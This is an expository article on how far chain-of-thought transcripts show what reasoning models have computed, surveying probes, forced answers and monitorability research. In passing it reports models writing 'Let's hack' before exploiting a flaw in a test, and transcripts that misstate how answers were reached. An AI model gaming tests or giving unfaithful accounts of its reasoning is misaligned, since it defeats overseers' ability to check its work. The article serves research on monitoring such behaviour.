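# Chain-of-thought transcripts as evidence of what a language model has worked out

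## How a reasoning transcript is produced and what happens behind it

A large language model is a program that continues text. Since 2024 the leading developers have trained their models to write at length before answering. Such a model responds to a mathematics problem by first writing what looks like working, with trial calculations, checks and changes of plan, and then stating a result. Researchers call the text between the question and the final answer the model's chain of thought, or transcript. They call a model trained this way a reasoning model.

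Many people read transcripts as evidence of what the model knew and when. Mathematicians look in them for the origin of a proof's main idea, and safety researchers look for signs that a model is about to misbehave. People disagree about how good this evidence is. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), the journalist John Pavlus recalls that a team at Apple described the apparent reasoning as an illusion, and that reasoning models then won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Correct answers do not settle the dispute, because a model could reach them by a different path from the one in the transcript.

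### One token at a time

Language models handle text as tokens: words, pieces of words, digits and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. A model performs one operation. It takes a sequence of tokens and assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The surrounding software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as

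*S*ₖ₊₁ = *S*ₖ ⊕ *M*(*S*ₖ)

where *S*₀ is the user's question, *S*ₖ is the sequence after *k* rounds, *M* is the model together with the random draw, and ⊕ means "append". The same loop produces the working and the final answer.

Inside *M*, each position in the sequence starts as a list of numbers representing its token. The list then passes through a stack of layers, dozens in a large model. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) describe each layer as a read, in which an attention mechanism gathers information from earlier positions, followed by a computation, in which a second component transforms that information. The list at a given position after a given layer is a hidden state, and researchers also call its numbers activations. The model computes the probabilities for the next token from the final layer's hidden state at the last position.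 Each token gets practically the same amount of processing, whether it is "the" or a digit that determines the answer to the problem.

Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for software developers, gives the example of a model finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. Suppose the text has reached "1071 = 2 × 462 +". Attention brings information about the three numbers together at the final position, the layers compute the remainder, and 147 comes out as the most probable next token. The software appends 147 to the text, which becomes the input for later rounds, so the next line, 462 = 3 × 147 + 21, can use it. One more division leaves no remainder, so the answer is 21.

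### Two routes from one step to the next

Levy and colleagues compare this loop to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, the person's memory resets to what it was when they entered the room. In each interval, they may read the board and add one word. They would write down intermediate results, but would do some of the sums mentally and record only the outcome. They might also use private abbreviations that an observer would misread.

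One round of computation affects the next through the tokens the model writes and also through the values it computed at earlier positions. When the model processes a new position, attention at each layer reads these values, which can include results that never became words. If the layers had already worked out the final answer, 21, while the text was still on its first line, a later position could use that number before any token stated it. The software normally stores these values in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them.

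Levy and colleagues call the tokens the sole carrier of information between rounds, because the model can recompute everything in the cache from them. If an engineer deletes the cache and runs the model again over the same tokens, the same hidden states come back. But this requires the model's own weights, the numbers fixed in training, so a person who has only the text cannot do it. For anyone asking what the model had worked out at some point, the cache is therefore a memory in addition to the text, even though the text determines everything in the cache.

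The two routes also differ in which layers they can reach. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that stored values only move up through the model's layers. At later positions, a result from layer 20 is available to layer 21 and above, but never to layer 5. The model can return it to the lower layers only by writing it as a token. A serial computation, in which each step needs the result of the one before, will run out of layers if it is long enough and must then pass through the text. This holds for the Transformer, the standard design, but would hold less strongly for models that compute more between tokens.

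Wu and colleagues built a task to test how much models compute at one position for use at later ones. They trained two-layer models on streams of random numbers. At most positions the correct output was the current number, but at randomly chosen positions it was the sum of sin(10*x*) over the previous ten numbers. A model that small can't compute ten sines at once. It is easier to compute each number's sine when the number arrives and store it for later, even though it has no use at that point. Small auxiliary models trained to read quantities from the hidden states found these stored sines. The two-layer models stored them even when only one position in a hundred required the sum, so that about nine in ten were never used. In that setting their error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for models trained without any learning signal from later positions, which did little better than always answering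 zero (1.26).

On ordinary language, the same researchers found much less preparation in small models such as GPT-2. Features that helped predict the next word mostly helped with later words too, but there was no sign that training had put them there for that reason. Preparation became noticeable at 2.8 billion parameters, which is still tiny by present standards. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that preparation also depends on the task. Its experiments measured how much information the hidden states from before the first output token contain about the hidden states behind later tokens. On strings from an artificial grammar, the connection faded within a few tokens, while on path-finding problems it held steady or grew. Models therefore do use the second route when it helps with the task, but these experiments are too small to show how much information a large reasoning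 model carries that way.

A model may use the tokens in its transcript differently from how a person would read them. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42) in which each term depends on all the earlier ones. A program that appends one term per round needs the list to continue, but a reader cannot tell from the list how the program calculates the terms. Another program could add ten to each term when writing it and subtract ten when reading it back. Its record would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and it would calculate just as well. The example shows that the loop of writing and rereading tokens permits such a code, but it is not evidence that any model uses one. Answering that question requires looking at how models learn to write their working.

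### From prompting to training on answers

Long written reasoning began as a prompting technique. Around 2022, researchers found that language models did better on problems with several steps if the prompt included worked examples or just an instruction to think step by step. They called this chain-of-thought prompting. The models had no special training for it, and Korbak and colleagues observe that the reasoning they wrote was under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the rest of their output.

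OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, introduced a change in training, with reasoning models learning to produce working through reinforcement learning. In this method, a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. In the simplest version, the developer supplies problems with answers that a program can check. The model writes a transcript and an answer, the program scores the answer, and training adjusts the weights to make the token choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. Over many rounds, transcripts grow longer and include more steps that raise the score, such as checking a result by another method.

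The reward in this scheme depends on the answer, so a transcript with a wrong step, a missing step or a page of irrelevant text still earns full reward if the final answer is right. Korbak and colleagues compare the text in this respect to the model's activations, since training shapes it only through what it contributes to a rewarded result. In *Reasoning Theater*, a summary of experiments on when models settle on their answers, the interpretability company Goodfire concludes that the text has to be useful to the model but that the reward does not require it to be an accurate report.

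Korbak and colleagues argue that models still have a strong tendency to use words in their ordinary senses, because they learned to predict an enormous amount of human writing before any reinforcement learning. They also see an advantage in a reward that ignores the transcript. If training doesn't penalise unseemly reasoning, the transcript may include things the model has learned to leave out of its public answers. For example, models have written phrases like "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test.

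The same paper lists several ways this advantage can weaken. The same weights produce the transcript and the answer, so training a model to give pleasing answers can also affect the reasoning it writes. Some developers may reward short transcripts, or steps that look valid. Much more training on answers alone could make the transcript stop being readable English. How far one can trust a transcript therefore depends partly on how the particular model was trained, which the transcript does not record.

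### Raw, abridged and reconstructed transcripts

Readers often see an edited version or a later account of the text a model produced, rather than the text itself. A raw transcript is the text exactly as generated. An abridged transcript is a shortened or rewritten version. A reconstructed transcript is an account that a person or a model wrote afterwards from the original text, for instance to explain how a result came about.

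In late 2026 most users of the main commercial models see abridged transcripts or none. Anthropic has no setting that returns the raw text. Users can ask for a summary, which a different model writes, but it is off by default on recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. Some of these models may refuse a request to set out their internal reasoning in the answer instead. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning tokens of its GPT-6.2 Astra and supplies a summary only to users who opt in. Google returns summaries for its Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 series. The French company Mistral is an exception among commercial providers. Its Small and Medium models return their full thinking when the user selects high reasoning effort.

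When OpenAI released o1, Willison remarked in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* that customers were paying for reasoning tokens they could not see. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, but the Claude 4 models return summaries instead, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*. Anthropic says it made this change to prevent misuse. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025), a guide to two models whose weights the company published, gives other reasons for hiding raw reasoning. It can contain harmful material, and it can reveal instructions that a developer meant to keep private. The guide lets developers and safety researchers read the raw text but tells them to show end users a summary.

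Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the main source of raw transcripts. Moonshot AI's *use thinking models*, for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, for the V4 models, both describe returning the reasoning in a separate field from the answer. Neither guide mentions any summarising. People who run the weights on their own machines do not have to rely on the guides, because they have access to every token and hidden state. Most experiments that compare a transcript with the activations behind it therefore use open-weight models. For the leading closed models, only the companies that own them can make the comparison.

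A summary leaves out details of how the reasoning proceeded. The worked example of 1071 and 462 is a summary by a second model, so a reader cannot tell whether the original went straight to the method or tried something else first, or exactly where 21 first appeared. The companies do disclose how many tokens the raw text contained, since customers pay for them. OpenAI gives a range from a few hundred to tens of thousands, so a one-paragraph summary may represent a text as long as a short book.

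### Two inferences from the text to the model

Readers who use a transcript as evidence rely on two inferences. One, the inference from presence, is that a statement in the text matches a fact about the model. For example, from the line with 21 in it, a reader infers that the model had reached 21 by then, and had done so through the divisions above it. This inference fails if the written steps did not produce the answer, or if the words serve a different purpose for the model than they appear to.

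A model can have a result before it appears in the transcript, because the model's stored values can carry the result across many tokens. The absence of the number 21 from the first line of working therefore does not show that the model had yet to work it out. Goodfire tested for this by comparing what a second model could infer from the text alone with what could be extracted from the first model's hidden states, and with what the first model answered when made to stop and answer immediately.

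Researchers disagree about how much a raw transcript shows about which steps a model did or didn't take. Levy and colleagues argue that the text is not a faithful explanation, and want researchers to decode the tokens as the state of a computation instead of reading them as prose. Korbak and colleagues accept that transcripts are incomplete, but argue that readers can still learn something true about the process by interpreting them carefully. If a transcript has been abridged, a missing step is even weaker evidence that the model didn't take it, because the step may have been in the original and left out of the summary. No fact about the model can fix this problem.

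## What it means for a model to have worked out an answer

A reader who concludes that a model "had reached 21" by some line of its transcript could mean any of six things:

1. The answer is decodable: someone with access to the hidden states could extract it from them.
2. The model would give the answer if someone stopped it there.
3. The model's later computation uses the answer.
4. The text states the answer.
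5. The model rates the answer as correct.
6. The model has a valid justification for the answer.

Each claim needs its own kind of evidence, and each can hold while the next one fails.

Researchers can decode an answer from a model's hidden states even when the model would not give that answer. Goodfire trained a classifier on the hidden states of a 1.5-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1. Throughout the model's reasoning, the classifier predicted its final answer much better than the replies it gave when interrupted and made to answer.

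A model can also give an answer that its later computation would never have used. Suppose a model is multiplying 17 by 24 digit by digit when a researcher interrupts and asks for the result. The request itself may cause the model to compute 408. Without the interruption, the model would have kept multiplying digit by digit, and no later step would have depended on an early 408.

Models sometimes use an answer before they state it. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso found in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) that hidden states from before the first word of reasoning often predict how a model will answer a yes-or-no question. When they pushed the hidden states towards the opposite answer, the models often switched to it.

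Transcripts also contain answers that the model goes on to reject. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, collected intermediate answers from transcripts and trained a classifier to predict from the model's hidden states whether each answer was correct. The classifier's scores were close to the actual success rates, so a low score gives some reason to think that the model doubts an answer it has just written. But the training labels came from an answer key, not from the model's own reports, so treating the score as the model's judgment of its answer is an interpretation.

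Finally, a model may be confident of an answer it can't justify, because it remembers the result of a well-known problem or has noticed a pattern in a few small cases. Cox and colleagues also found that, in some runs they had pushed towards a wrong answer, the transcript had true premises but a conclusion that didn't follow from them. A missing justification hardly matters for a multiplication, but mathematicians want the justification for a new theorem.

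Below, "the model holds an answer" means that the answer can be decoded or that the model gives it when stopped, depending on the test being discussed. This is a weaker claim than saying that the model believes the answer. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes further conditions that an internal representation should meet to count as belief-like.

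### Holding an answer and being likely to get it right

Predicting that a model will succeed is easier than finding its answer. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) trained a classifier to predict from hidden states whether a model's final answer would be correct. After only four tokens of reasoning, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.84, meaning that it would score a randomly chosen successful run above a randomly chosen failed one 84% of the time (chance is 50%). The model is unlikely to have solved the problems in four tokens, and the classifier could do well just by recognising easy questions.

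Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, shows how to separate the two explanations. Take every pair of one successful and one failed run, and let λ be the share of pairs in which both runs attempted the same problem. Then

AUROC(pooled) = λ · AUROC(within problems) + (1 − λ) · AUROC(between problems)

A predictor that uses only the question must rate two runs of the same problem equally, so its within-problem score is exactly 0.5. If researchers run each problem only once, as in David's experiment, λ is zero, and a high pooled score cannot show that the classifier has learned anything about the individual run.

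Bulut repeated the experiment on public data with 256 runs for each of 128 mathematics problems. The classifier's pooled score was 0.849, close to David's, but it scored 0.496 within the 22 problems that had enough failures to test. A predictor that used only the success rate of other attempts at the same problem reached 0.873 on 192,315 runs of DeepSeek-R1. A later check found some information about individual runs, but little on average, and most of it came from three problems. In two of these, the failed runs were much shorter than the successful ones because the model had answered with little reasoning.

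Other work supports the difficulty explanation. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) predicted success from hidden states before the model had generated anything, although its method did worse on questions that needed mathematical reasoning. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) found that hidden states from the same stage also predict how hard humans find a question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that leaving difficulty out of the comparison made the classifier's contribution look about three times as large. On a logic task, however, some of the signal remained when the question was held fixed, so difficulty may not explain all of it.

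This also affects how to read Zhang and colleagues, who tested their classifier across problems. Bulut predicts that its advantage would shrink considerably in a comparison within problems. To support the claim that a model holds 408, the classifier has to predict 408 itself, not just success.

### How researchers train and test a probe

A probe is a small classifier trained on hidden states. The simplest kind, a linear probe, takes the hidden state *h* at one token and computes

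*p* = softmax(*Ah* + *b*)

The matrix *A* has one row for each possible answer, so *Ah* + *b* gives each answer a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. To train the probe, researchers run the model on many questions, save its hidden states, and label each state with the answer the model eventually gave. They then adjust *A* and *b*, leaving the language model unchanged, until the probe assigns high probability to those labels.

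Researchers test the probe on questions left out of its training data. They have to divide the data by question, because hidden states from one transcript resemble each other. If some tokens of a transcript were in the training set and others in the test set, the probe could predict the label just by identifying the transcript. Researchers also have to choose whether to train the probe to predict the correct answer or the answer the model will give, which may be wrong.

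Linear probes often fail on transcripts. The post *Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought* reports that linear probes on Google's Gemma-3 27B performed near chance until the last 40 tokens of transcripts about 260 tokens long. The model may have had no answer until then, or the relevant information may have been at a few earlier tokens, where a probe applied to one token at a time would miss it.

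An attention probe can use the hidden states at all tokens so far. In its simplest form, it learns a vector *q*, gives the hidden state *h*ᵢ at each token a weight proportional to exp(*q* · *h*ᵢ), and applies a linear probe to the weighted average. Goodfire trained such probes on transcripts cut off at random points so they would work at any stage of the reasoning. On four-option general-knowledge questions, the best attention probe for DeepSeek-R1 predicted the model's final choice with 88% accuracy, averaged over all positions in the transcript. The best linear probe reached 32%, and chance was about 28%. The attention probe is the fairer test of what information is available to the model, because the model can also use values stored at earlier tokens.

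### Forced answers and text readers

Forced answering needs no training. Researchers cut the transcript at a chosen token, add the marker that ends the reasoning, and begin the answer so that the model's next token must complete it. For multiple-choice questions, Goodfire supplied the start of an answer field and compared the probabilities the model gave the four letters.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, adapted the method to open-ended mathematics. They cut each transcript after every sentence, added "Therefore, the final answer is", and let the model write a result. A separate program checked whether this result was mathematically equivalent to the answer the model gave after its full reasoning.

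Interrupting the model is a weakness of the method because, as Scalena and colleagues acknowledge, the added words push the model to settle on an answer when it might have gone on deliberating. The model also does some new computation between the cut and the answer. According to the post *Measuring beliefs of language models during chain of thought*, a forced answer shows what can be inferred from a partial transcript more than what the model was computing when it wrote that transcript. For example, if a transcript already contains 340, 68 and a plan to add them, a forced answer of 408 may show only that the model can add.

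The same post compares forced answering with resampling, in which the model finishes its reasoning normally from the cut, ten times. In its experiments on small models without reasoning training, the continuations usually reached the original answer even when the cut came early, while forced answers matched it only when the cut came near the end. Resampling shows which answer a run is likely to reach, which can be predictable long before the model has worked out the answer.

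A probe or a forced answer may succeed only because the transcript already reveals the answer. Researchers check for this with a text reader, a second model that sees the question and the partial transcript but no hidden states. Goodfire used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and instructed it to predict the first model's choice without solving the question. The instructions were to treat a review of the options as neutral and return "N/A" unless the wording pointed towards one of them. If the probe predicts the first model's final answer while the reader returns "N/A", the hidden states contain information that the reader did not find in the text.

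The size of that gap depends on the reader. Goodfire told its reader to prefer caution to an early guess, which delays its predictions, and not to solve the question, so it can't add 340 and 68. A reader trained for the task may do much better. In the work on looped models, a text reader trained to predict whether an answer would be correct did about as well as the probe. Much of what the probe found was therefore also in the text.

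### Commitment point and statement point

To say when a model reached an answer, one has to choose a test and a threshold. Let the transcript have *T* tokens and let *F* be the model's final answer. Let *s*(*t*) be the support for *F* at token *t*, meaning either the probability that the probe gives it or the share of forced answers that agree with it. For a threshold τ, the commitment point is

*C*(τ) = min { *t* : *s*(*u*) ≥ τ at every tested token *u* from *t* to *T* }

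and the statement point is

*S* = min { *t* : the text up to token *t* gives *F* as the answer }

The difference *S* − *C*(τ) is the model's lead over its text. A negative lead means the text gave the answer before the test detected a settled answer. The words "at every tested token" exclude an answer that the model held, abandoned and later returned to. They also mean that nobody can calculate the commitment point until the transcript is complete.

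Scalena and colleagues define commitment differently. They measure how confident the model is in its forced answer after each sentence, and take the sentence with the largest rise as the commitment boundary. They also sort sentences into three stages. If confidence is below a threshold, the model has no guess. Above the threshold, it has either a final guess, which matches its eventual answer, or a "mid-guess", which does not. Finding the commitment boundary requires no threshold, but every transcript has a largest rise, even if confidence grew gradually.

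In an invented example, a model has to choose the value of 17 × 24 from 391, 402, 408 and 414, and writes a transcript of 400 tokens. It restates the question, computes 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, and writes "so 408" at token 150. It then checks the result in two other ways and gives 408 as its final answer at token 390. A probe's probability for 408 rises above 0.9 at token 80 and stays above it. Researchers also cut the transcript at a series of points and make the model answer 20 times at each, with some randomness in the sampling. At every cut from token 120 onwards, at least 18 of the 20 answers are 408.

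At a threshold of 0.9, the model committed at token 80 according to the probe and at token 120 according to forced answering. Now suppose the probe stays above 0.95 only from token 130, and 19 of 20 forced answers agree only from token 155.

| Test | Commitment point at τ = 0.9 | Lead over the text | Commitment point at τ = 0.95 | Lead over the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 80 | 70 tokens | 130 | 20 tokens |
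| Forced answers | 120 | 30 tokens | 155 | −5 tokens |

The stricter threshold removes most of the probe's lead and all of the lead by forced answering, even though the model did the same thing. The two thresholds differ by one forced answer in 20, and a sample of 20 is too small to distinguish them. If 18 of 20 agree, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.70 to 0.97. A researcher who compared the probe with the declaration at token 390 instead of the first statement at token 150 would report a lead of 310 tokens, but the model would have spent most of those tokens checking an answer it had already written.

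The probe's result at token 80 also doesn't show what the model had computed. Since 7 × 4 = 28, the product must end in 8, and 408 is the only option that does. A model could pick 408 from the last digit before doing the rest of the multiplication. The answer would be decodable at token 80, and the model might give it if stopped there, but its reason for choosing 408 would depend on one of the four options being right.

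### Objections to probes

A powerful enough probe could find 17 and 24 in the hidden states and do the multiplication itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a check on how much a probe can learn by itself. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model, and then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task in which each word in the vocabulary had a random label, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task. A larger neural-network probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The larger probe's success on parts of speech was weaker evidence about ELMo because it did nearly as well on random labels.

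*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but objects that random labels create a trivial task unlike natural language. For transcripts, random labels also fail to rule out a probe that works out the answer itself. When Goodfire trained an attention probe on random labels, its accuracy fell to 28%, about chance, so the original probe probably had not learned the task by itself from arbitrary patterns. But a probe that multiplied 17 by 24 would also fail on random labels. Using a probe too simple to multiply is a better safeguard against that possibility.

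Another objection is that a model may not use what a probe can decode. To test this, researchers have to change the hidden states and see whether the model's behaviour changes. They can delete the information the probe relies on (ablation), push the hidden states along the probe's direction (steering), or copy hidden states from one run into another (patching). *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) deleted linguistic properties from the hidden states of the language model BERT. How well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much deleting that property affected BERT's predictions.

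Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained very small models to close nested brackets in the right order. Probes could read from the hidden states how deeply nested each position was, but deleting that information made almost no difference to performance. The models needed a single attention link from each closing bracket to its partner. Blocking that link reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link reduced it by about one point. Some decodable information did help the models form the link, so decodability and use were not completely separate.

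Interventions on larger models have given mixed results. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that steering along a probe's direction had no more effect than steering in random directions. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that many features a probe relied on could change without affecting the model's answers. But Cox and colleagues flipped answers more often by steering along the probe's direction than by steering equally far in unrelated directions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes an experiment that copied hidden states from a reasoning run into a run in which the model answered immediately. On average, copying 17% of the states was enough to recover the answer in Llama 3.1 8B, and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B.

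A probe may also be detecting the next word rather than the final answer. Just before a model writes "408", its hidden state must contain the information to produce that token, even if the model is only listing the options. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, using puzzles with several candidate answers. They looked at the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, in runs where it had not yet named the right one. A probe trained to predict the candidate about to appear was right 97% of the time, while a probe of the same design trained to predict the final answer was right 22% of the time, against a chance level of 19%.

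Han and colleagues found the opposite in a reasoning model answering general-knowledge questions. The final answer was much easier to decode than the next option mentioned, even at positions before the text had mentioned any option. The model, task and type of probe all differed from those in the puzzle experiment, so it is not clear which difference reversed the result. Researchers can address the objection by training one probe for the final answer and another for the next option at the same positions, and reporting both results.

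Guessing and bias can also make a model seem to have worked out an answer early. With four options, a random guess is right a quarter of the time, and some models favour particular letters. The smallest model in *Measuring beliefs of language models during chain of thought* chose C on 74% of questions when it answered without reasoning. The preferred letter sometimes changed with the position in the transcript, and probes trained on forced answers learned this pattern. As a result, the model's beliefs seemed to shift during the reasoning, but most of this effect disappeared once the author balanced the data.

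A question-only baseline, which makes the same prediction without using the reasoning, shows how much of a probe's success comes from such patterns or from the question itself. The model's wrong answers provide another check. On 102 questions that the reasoning model got wrong, Han and colleagues' probe predicted the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct answer 12% of the time, so it was tracking the model's answer and had not simply learned to solve the questions.

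None of these replies deals with open-ended mathematics. A four-option probe can't cover the possible answers to a mathematics problem, which may be any number or formula. *Measuring beliefs* tried to train probes to predict numerical values, largely without success. Scalena and colleagues instead train their probe to predict the stage of the reasoning (no guess, mid-guess or final guess) and use forced answering to get the answer itself. But they also used forced answering to label the stages in the training data, so the probe can inherit that method's errors. For most mathematics, then, evidence about when a model held a particular answer comes mainly from interrupting it.

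### Measuring what a sentence is worth as evidence

People who have only the transcript cannot run any of these tests, but they can ask how strongly its wording supports a claim about the model. The standard measure is the likelihood ratio. For a hypothesis *H* and an observation *E*,

LR = P(*E* | *H*) / P(*E* | not *H*)

The likelihood ratio is how often an observation *E* occurs when a hypothesis *H* is true, divided by how often it occurs when *H* is false. Multiplying the prior odds of *H* by this ratio gives the odds of *H* after seeing *E*. If the ratio is 1, *E* is not evidence either way.

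Suppose, again with invented figures, that text such as "still unsure" appears at a certain point in 40% of runs where the model already holds its final answer and in 90% of runs where it does not. The likelihood ratio is 0.40 / 0.90, or about 0.44. A reader who initially gave a 50% probability that the model held its answer, which is odds of 1 to 1, should move to odds of 0.44 to 1, or a probability of 31%, after seeing the text. The text is evidence that the model has not settled on an answer, but a reader who always drew that conclusion from it would be wrong almost a third of the time.

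With the same figures, the absence of such text is stronger evidence. Such text is missing from 60% of runs where the model holds the answer and 10% of runs where it does not, so the likelihood ratio is 6 and the probability rises from 50% to 86%. The result also depends on the reader's initial probability. On an easy question, where a reader might begin at 90%, "still unsure" lowers the probability only to 80%.

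To replace these with real figures, researchers have to sort runs by whether the model held the answer, which requires a probe or forced answers and a threshold. The likelihood ratio therefore depends on those choices, and it may not carry over to another model or to harder questions. Repeated phrases also may not be separate evidence. If "still unsure" appeared three times and the instances were independent, the probability that the model held the answer would fall from 50% to 8%. But a model that habitually produces the phrase will repeat it whether or not it has an answer, so the second and third instances add very little evidence.

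## Answers the model holds before it writes them

Several research groups have measured how early in the chain of thought a model holds its answer to real questions. Outside mathematics, they mostly use multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions. Goodfire ran probes, forced answering and a text reader on the same transcripts from two open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B.

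### Recall questions and harder questions

The questions came from two benchmarks, and each question had four options. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, which usually take several steps to answer. Goodfire trained its probes on MMLU questions, tested them on 528 other MMLU questions, and then applied them unchanged to 157 questions from GPQA.

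On MMLU, the probes and the forced answers predicted the model's final choice with high accuracy from the start of the reasoning, while the text reader reached similar accuracy only later. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 transcripts, the probe's confidence in the final answer stayed at 90% or higher from start to finish. On a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe had over 90% confidence in option B before the model had written a word. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times.

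On GPQA, all three tests started lower and improved together. Goodfire summarised the contrast with a score based on how fast accuracy rises over the transcript:

gap score = | slope of probe accuracy − slope of reader accuracy |

Goodfire calculated a second score using forced answers instead of the probe. The table also shows the results when Goodfire stopped the reasoning as soon as the probe was confident enough and used the probe's choice as the answer.

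| Model and benchmark | Gap score, probe | Gap score, forced answers | Tokens saved by stopping early | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 | 67.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 | 33.4% | 100.8% |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 | 61.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 | 26.1% | 98.2% |

If position in the transcript runs from 0 to 1, a score of 0.417 means the reader gained about 42 percentage points more than the probe from start to finish. A probe that stayed 30 points ahead of the reader throughout would score zero, so DeepSeek-R1 could still have had a lead over its text on GPQA despite its tiny score there. At the start of the reasoning, at least one of the probe and the forced answer was right on about 60% of GPQA questions, compared with 44% expected from two independent random guesses. The contrast between easy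 and hard questions is also much weaker for GPT-OSS, whose score on GPQA is about half its score on MMLU. But its probe transferred poorly to GPQA, with an average accuracy of 51% against 68% for DeepSeek-R1, so its GPQA score is harder to interpret.

Larger models held their answers earlier. Averaged over whole MMLU transcripts, probe accuracy was 55% for a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, 73% for a 32-billion version and 88% for the full model. Goodfire attributes this to larger models recalling more facts outright, which makes the same question easier for them. But the models differ in more than size, because the smaller versions are Qwen2.5 models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The probes also failed at many layers of the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions, possibly because the probes' training was unstable.

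The savings from stopping early depend on how confident the probe has to be. The DeepSeek-R1 figures in the table use a 95% threshold. Lowering it to 80% on GPQA saved half the tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy, and the paper's abstract gives savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA. On average, then, the later text did little for accuracy, but it did matter on some questions. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 had to give the output of a line of Python 3, and the probe reached 90% confidence in the answer that would be right in Python 2. Stopping there would have kept the mistake, which the model corrected after its text brought up the difference between the versions at step 38.

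### Before the first word of reasoning

Cox and colleagues looked for the answer at the last token of the prompt, which was the colon in "Let's think step by step:". They used five models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. These models follow instructions but have had no reinforcement learning to produce long reasoning. The models had to decide whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether an action was socially acceptable, whether a sentence about sport was plausible, and whether a conclusion followed from some premises.

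Their probe was a single direction in the space of hidden states,

*w* = μ(yes) − μ(no)

where μ(yes) is the average hidden state at the colon over training questions to which the model went on to answer yes, and μ(no) is the same average for no. They scored each new question by how closely its hidden state pointed along *w*. The AUROC was at least 0.988 for every model on anachronisms and social judgments, and between 0.81 and 0.96 on sport. On logical deduction it was only 0.69 to 0.88.

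Logical deduction was also the task on which written reasoning helped most. Gemma 2 9B got 65% of answers right without it and 90% with it. Cox and colleagues conclude that models work out these answers during the reasoning. The comparison between tasks fits that conclusion, but the comparison between models on logical deduction counts against it. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning and also had the most predictable answers beforehand (AUROC 0.88), while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the least predictable (0.69). A low AUROC may therefore mean only that a model is bad at the task.

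Cox and colleagues ran two further tests of how firmly the models held these early answers. When they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, the answer changed in at most 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they replaced it with a slightly altered version that supported the opposite answer, between 52% and 78% of answers changed on anachronisms, where the probes were almost perfect. So a model can have an answer before it starts writing and still change it if the written reasoning supports a different one.

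The steering experiment tested whether *w* influenced the answer. Cox and colleagues added a multiple of *w* to the hidden state at every token after the prompt, in the direction of the wrong answer. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, a conference summary of the work, reports that this changed over 50% of answers. That figure alone is weak evidence, because a model too disrupted to reason would guess and pick the other answer half the time. The better evidence is that adding equally large vectors in random directions changed fewer answers.

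Steering also changed the reasoning. In one example, a model that had correctly judged a sentence about Lionel Messi to be implausible wrote under steering that he was a basketball player, which made the sentence plausible. Cox and colleagues argue that a model has to reason competently to choose a false premise that fits its conclusion. But such cases were a minority. Cox and colleagues had another model, GPT-5 mini, classify the transcripts, and rechecked a random sample of 200. By GPT-5 mini's original labels, 47 of the 200 had a false premise that supported the answer, 40 had true premises that did not support it, and 108 had a false premise and a conclusion that did not follow even from that. This last group looks more like general disruption. The steering also continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have acted partly on the answer word itself, as Cox and colleagues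 acknowledge.

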